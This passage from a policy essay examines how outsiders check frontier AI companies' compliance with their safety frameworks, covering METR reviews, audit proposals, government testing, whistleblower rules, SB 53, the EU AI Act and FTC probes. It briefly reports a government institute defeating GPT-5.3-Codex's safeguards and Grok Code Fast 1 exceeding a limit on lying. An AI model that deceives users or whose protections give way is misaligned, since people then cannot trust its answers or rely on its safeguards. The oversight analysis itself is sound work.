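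METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the automated research threshold. Mowshowitz reports that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the assessment alongside Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company appeared to have crossed the threshold. Within days, Anthropic declared the threshold crossed. METR may not have caused the declaration, but the episode shows that outsiders with enough access can classify a model themselves instead of waiting for the company.

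METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) drew on a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR had more direct access to non-public information than in its earlier work with companies, and more freedom to decide what to publish. It tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

All this work mainly concerns how dangerous the models are, rather than whether companies kept their promises. A company that tests a harmless model a month late has broken its policy, though a reviewer may rightly call the risk low. A company can also fully follow a weak policy and release a dangerous model.

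### Reviews of compliance

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an independent party check whether a company follows its own framework. By May 2025, only Anthropic and G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, had promised to commission such reviews. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still provides for one about once a year, covering the policy's main procedural commitments but "not substantive outcomes". The reviewer could check whether Anthropic published its risk report within six months, but wouldn't have to find out whether its weapons filters work. The policy doesn't require Anthropic to publish the findings.

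Anthropic has separate rules for outside review of its risk reports. A review is compulsory only if a report covers a model that crosses the automated research threshold and the public version leaves out so much that readers can't judge the conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide that a report meets the second condition. The trust can also request a review at any time, but had not done so for the August report, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic has now declared the research threshold met, so its next report may be the first for which a review is compulsory.

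The terms of such a review would be better than those METR had in May and October. The trust must approve the reviewers, who can't have a financial interest in Anthropic or depend entirely on work for AI companies. They receive the report within a week of the board receiving it, with redactions only for legal reasons, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. They must protect confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like, including criticism of Anthropic's conduct. GovAI objects that the conditions for a compulsory review are too narrow. Anthropic says there are no well-established organizations for this work, and GovAI replies that committing to work with them would encourage people to create them.

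How much a compliance review can reveal depends on what the reviewer sees. Homewood and colleagues distinguish four kinds of information:

- structural, such as organization charts and published policies;
- procedural, such as internal reports on how the company applies them;
- operational, such as interviews with the staff who do the work;
- technical, such as monitoring systems and computer code.

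The minimal version of the proposed review uses only structural information, publicly acknowledges that a review took place, and doesn't delay any releases or development work if the company has broken its rules. A reviewer working on those terms might confirm that the company ordered a precaution without checking whether it was carried out. The comprehensive version uses all four kinds of information, happens every year, and delays certain releases or development work until the company complies in key areas.

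The reviewer also needs something definite to check. Homewood and colleagues suggest translating the framework into a list of controls. "Strong protection for model weights" might become a rule that two people must approve each access, which the reviewer can check against the access log. The company could also replace a statement that it "may" consult experts with one specifying when it will. Without such changes, a review could become a formality, because almost any conduct would satisfy the wording.

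The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) proposed in 2026 that auditors state how much assurance their work provides. Its scale has four levels, from audits of one system over a limited period to continuous checking that would work even if the company tried to deceive the auditors. These labels would help readers of METR's work, since a review based on one document can otherwise look as authoritative as an assessment based on months of internal data. But the level describes only how thorough the audit was, so an audit with a high level could still find that the company is careless.

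### Government testers

Government institutes test models, usually with the developer's cooperation. Anthropic lists the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation among the organizations that have evaluated its models. These institutes are most useful for finding out whether safeguards work. The UK institute took about ten hours to develop a method that defeated many of the protections on GPT-5.3-Codex. That result is better evidence of how well the protections work than OpenAI's description of the filters.

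A successful attack doesn't by itself show that a company broke its policy, because most frameworks promise "sufficient" protection without saying how many hours of attack it must withstand. These institutes also don't normally examine when the company ran its tests or how it classified the results.

The public may not see the government's findings either. In June 2026, an American executive order called for a voluntary arrangement that would let the government examine leading models up to 30 days before release. By early November, the administration was refusing to release information about it, according to *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, 2026). Testing before release gives officials a chance to act in time, but if they don't publish the rules or results, outsiders have to trust the government as well as the company.

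### What employees can report

Employees are often the only people who see a decision being made. Someone who was in the meeting knows whether managers discussed the test results before the launch date or after it.

Anthropic's policy lets staff report suspected breaches anonymously to a choice of recipients, including at least one executive who doesn't report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. A complaint about that officer also goes to a board member. The board receives a quarterly summary of all complaints, including unsubstantiated ones. At least 200 employees can read the unredacted risk reports, so they can object if the public version leaves out something important. Anthropic also promises that its agreements with staff won't stop them from publicly raising safety concerns.

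California's SB 53, which covers the most advanced AI models, bars companies from retaliating against employees responsible for managing severe risks who report a serious danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates on their response to the person who made the report. An engineer outside the safety teams may also notice a missing safeguard, but has less protection under these provisions.

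Staff may still keep quiet. Homewood and colleagues cite research showing that people fear retaliation, doubt that speaking up will change anything, and may be dishonest as a group when they share a reward. At an AI company, that reward can be a rise in the value of everybody's shares after a successful release. But Homewood and colleagues also cite evidence that employees sometimes tell reviewers things they have not told senior management. A reviewer who interviews staff privately may therefore hear about problems that never reached the company's own reporting channel.

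### What the law enforces

Laws in California, New York and Illinois, along with the European Union's code of practice, largely turn companies' own safety frameworks into legal duties. Gallagher explains that the California and New York laws require developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and that the EU code imposes similar obligations on companies that sign it. The code is voluntary, but the penalties come from the EU's AI Act, which is binding.

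| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

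Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect in January 2027. In *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028. The audit requirement addresses the biggest gap in the California law, which does not provide for independent verification. California officials have to learn of a breach from the company, a whistleblower or someone who reads the company's documents closely. Developers must send the state quarterly summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of AI, but they write these themselves.

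The maximum fines are much larger in the EU than in California. Gallagher points out that Anthropic was reportedly approaching $20 billion in annual revenue in early 2026. A $1 million fine in California would equal about 26 minutes of revenue at that rate, while the EU's maximum for a company with that turnover would be $600 million. A breach in California could still be expensive if it damaged a company's reputation or helped other people sue, but the fine alone would be cheaper than almost any delay to a major release.

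No fines under California's SB 53 or the EU rules are publicly known so far. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, an early test of SB 53, depended on what OpenAI's framework meant. No independent body could settle that question before the release. A court could eventually settle it, but by then customers would have been using the model for months or years.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can compel companies to hand over internal records, whereas METR can only ask for them. CBS News (2026), in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, reported in October that the agency had demanded documents from Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, reported later that month that the FTC also wanted testimony from executives. The FTC is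 using its power over unfair and deceptive business practices, so it could in principle act on a misleading public statement even if the statement isn't part of a company's legal framework. It has not announced a finding against either company.

The fastest intervention came in June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This had nothing to do with safety frameworks. Lawfare calls the resulting system a de facto licensing regime. The government can evidently stop a model within days of its launch. But officials don't have to show that the company broke a promise, and keeping every promise doesn't guarantee that they won't intervene. How well this power protects the public depends on how well those officials understand the danger.

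### Objections to outside checks

Companies have good reason to limit what outsiders see, because someone who knows exactly how a company protects its weights is better placed to steal them. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They suggest precautions from other industries, such as letting reviewers read documents only in a supervised room, recording every file they open, and dividing the work so that nobody sees everything. Reviewers can also improve security by finding holes before a thief does.

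These precautions keep secrets from leaking through the reviewer, but they don't make more of the evidence public. METR saw much more in November than readers did, so readers have to trust METR instead of Anthropic. That is an improvement only if METR is independent and competent. Secrets matter less for most questions about compliance. A reviewer can confirm that a safeguard was running by a certain date without explaining how it works, so a company would find it hard to justify redacting the answer.

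A company that pays its auditor can replace it the next year. Homewood and colleagues warn that auditors may be lenient to keep large clients, especially if they sell them other services, although auditors also need a reputation for honesty. METR avoids part of this problem because donations fund its work, but it still depends on the companies it assesses. They give it free access to their models, and it can't do an assessment like November's unless a company agrees. Anthropic's rule that its trust must approve reviewers helps a little, and letting a regulator appoint them would help more.

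There are also too few people who can do the work. Homewood and colleagues rate the large accounting firms high on compliance reviews but low on AI expertise. They rate organizations like METR high on AI expertise but low on compliance reviews, and propose combining the two kinds of organization. METR took about two months, from 6 March to 8 May, to complete and publish its review of one section of one risk report, so it could not do the same for every model from every developer.

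Much of a compliance review doesn't require AI expertise. An ordinary auditor can compare the date of a test with the date of a release, or find out which version of a policy applied. AI specialists are needed mainly to judge whether a test was good enough, whether the company interpreted the result reasonably, and whether a filter can withstand attack. If auditors check the dates and signatures, METR and similar groups can spend their time on those judgements.

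The hardest objection to answer is that companies may promise less when their promises become enforceable. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. According to Gallagher, it defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them, while the more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. An auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed the legal document, because it requires so little. xAI's limit on lying shows the same incentive to promise less. Anyone could see that Grok Code Fast 1 had exceeded 50 percent, but an outsider could hardly show that a company had broken a promise of only "appropriate" honesty.

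GovAI argues that an honest, weaker promise is better than a strong one that the company won't keep. It is better for readers who want to know what a company will do, but it doesn't make the models any safer. Gallagher proposes to stop companies from writing the standards by which others judge them. In American financial reporting, an independent board writes the accounting rules and a federal regulator oversees the board. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed a version for AI in which the government sets the outcomes and licensed private bodies compete to develop technical methods for achieving them.

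Dean Ball, a policy analyst whom Gallagher quotes for the opposing view, argues that the technology changes too fast for legislators to write good technical rules, and that SB 53's flexibility may be a strength. Legislators could accept this and still require companies to keep dated test results, record which rule they applied and who made the decision, and give an auditor access to the results and records. These requirements would not depend on agreement about how dangerous a model may be, and they would stop companies from making their conduct harder to check by making vaguer promises. Congress may leave states little room to set such requirements. In March 2026, the White House recommended that federal law override state AI laws, but it did not propose a federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent verification.
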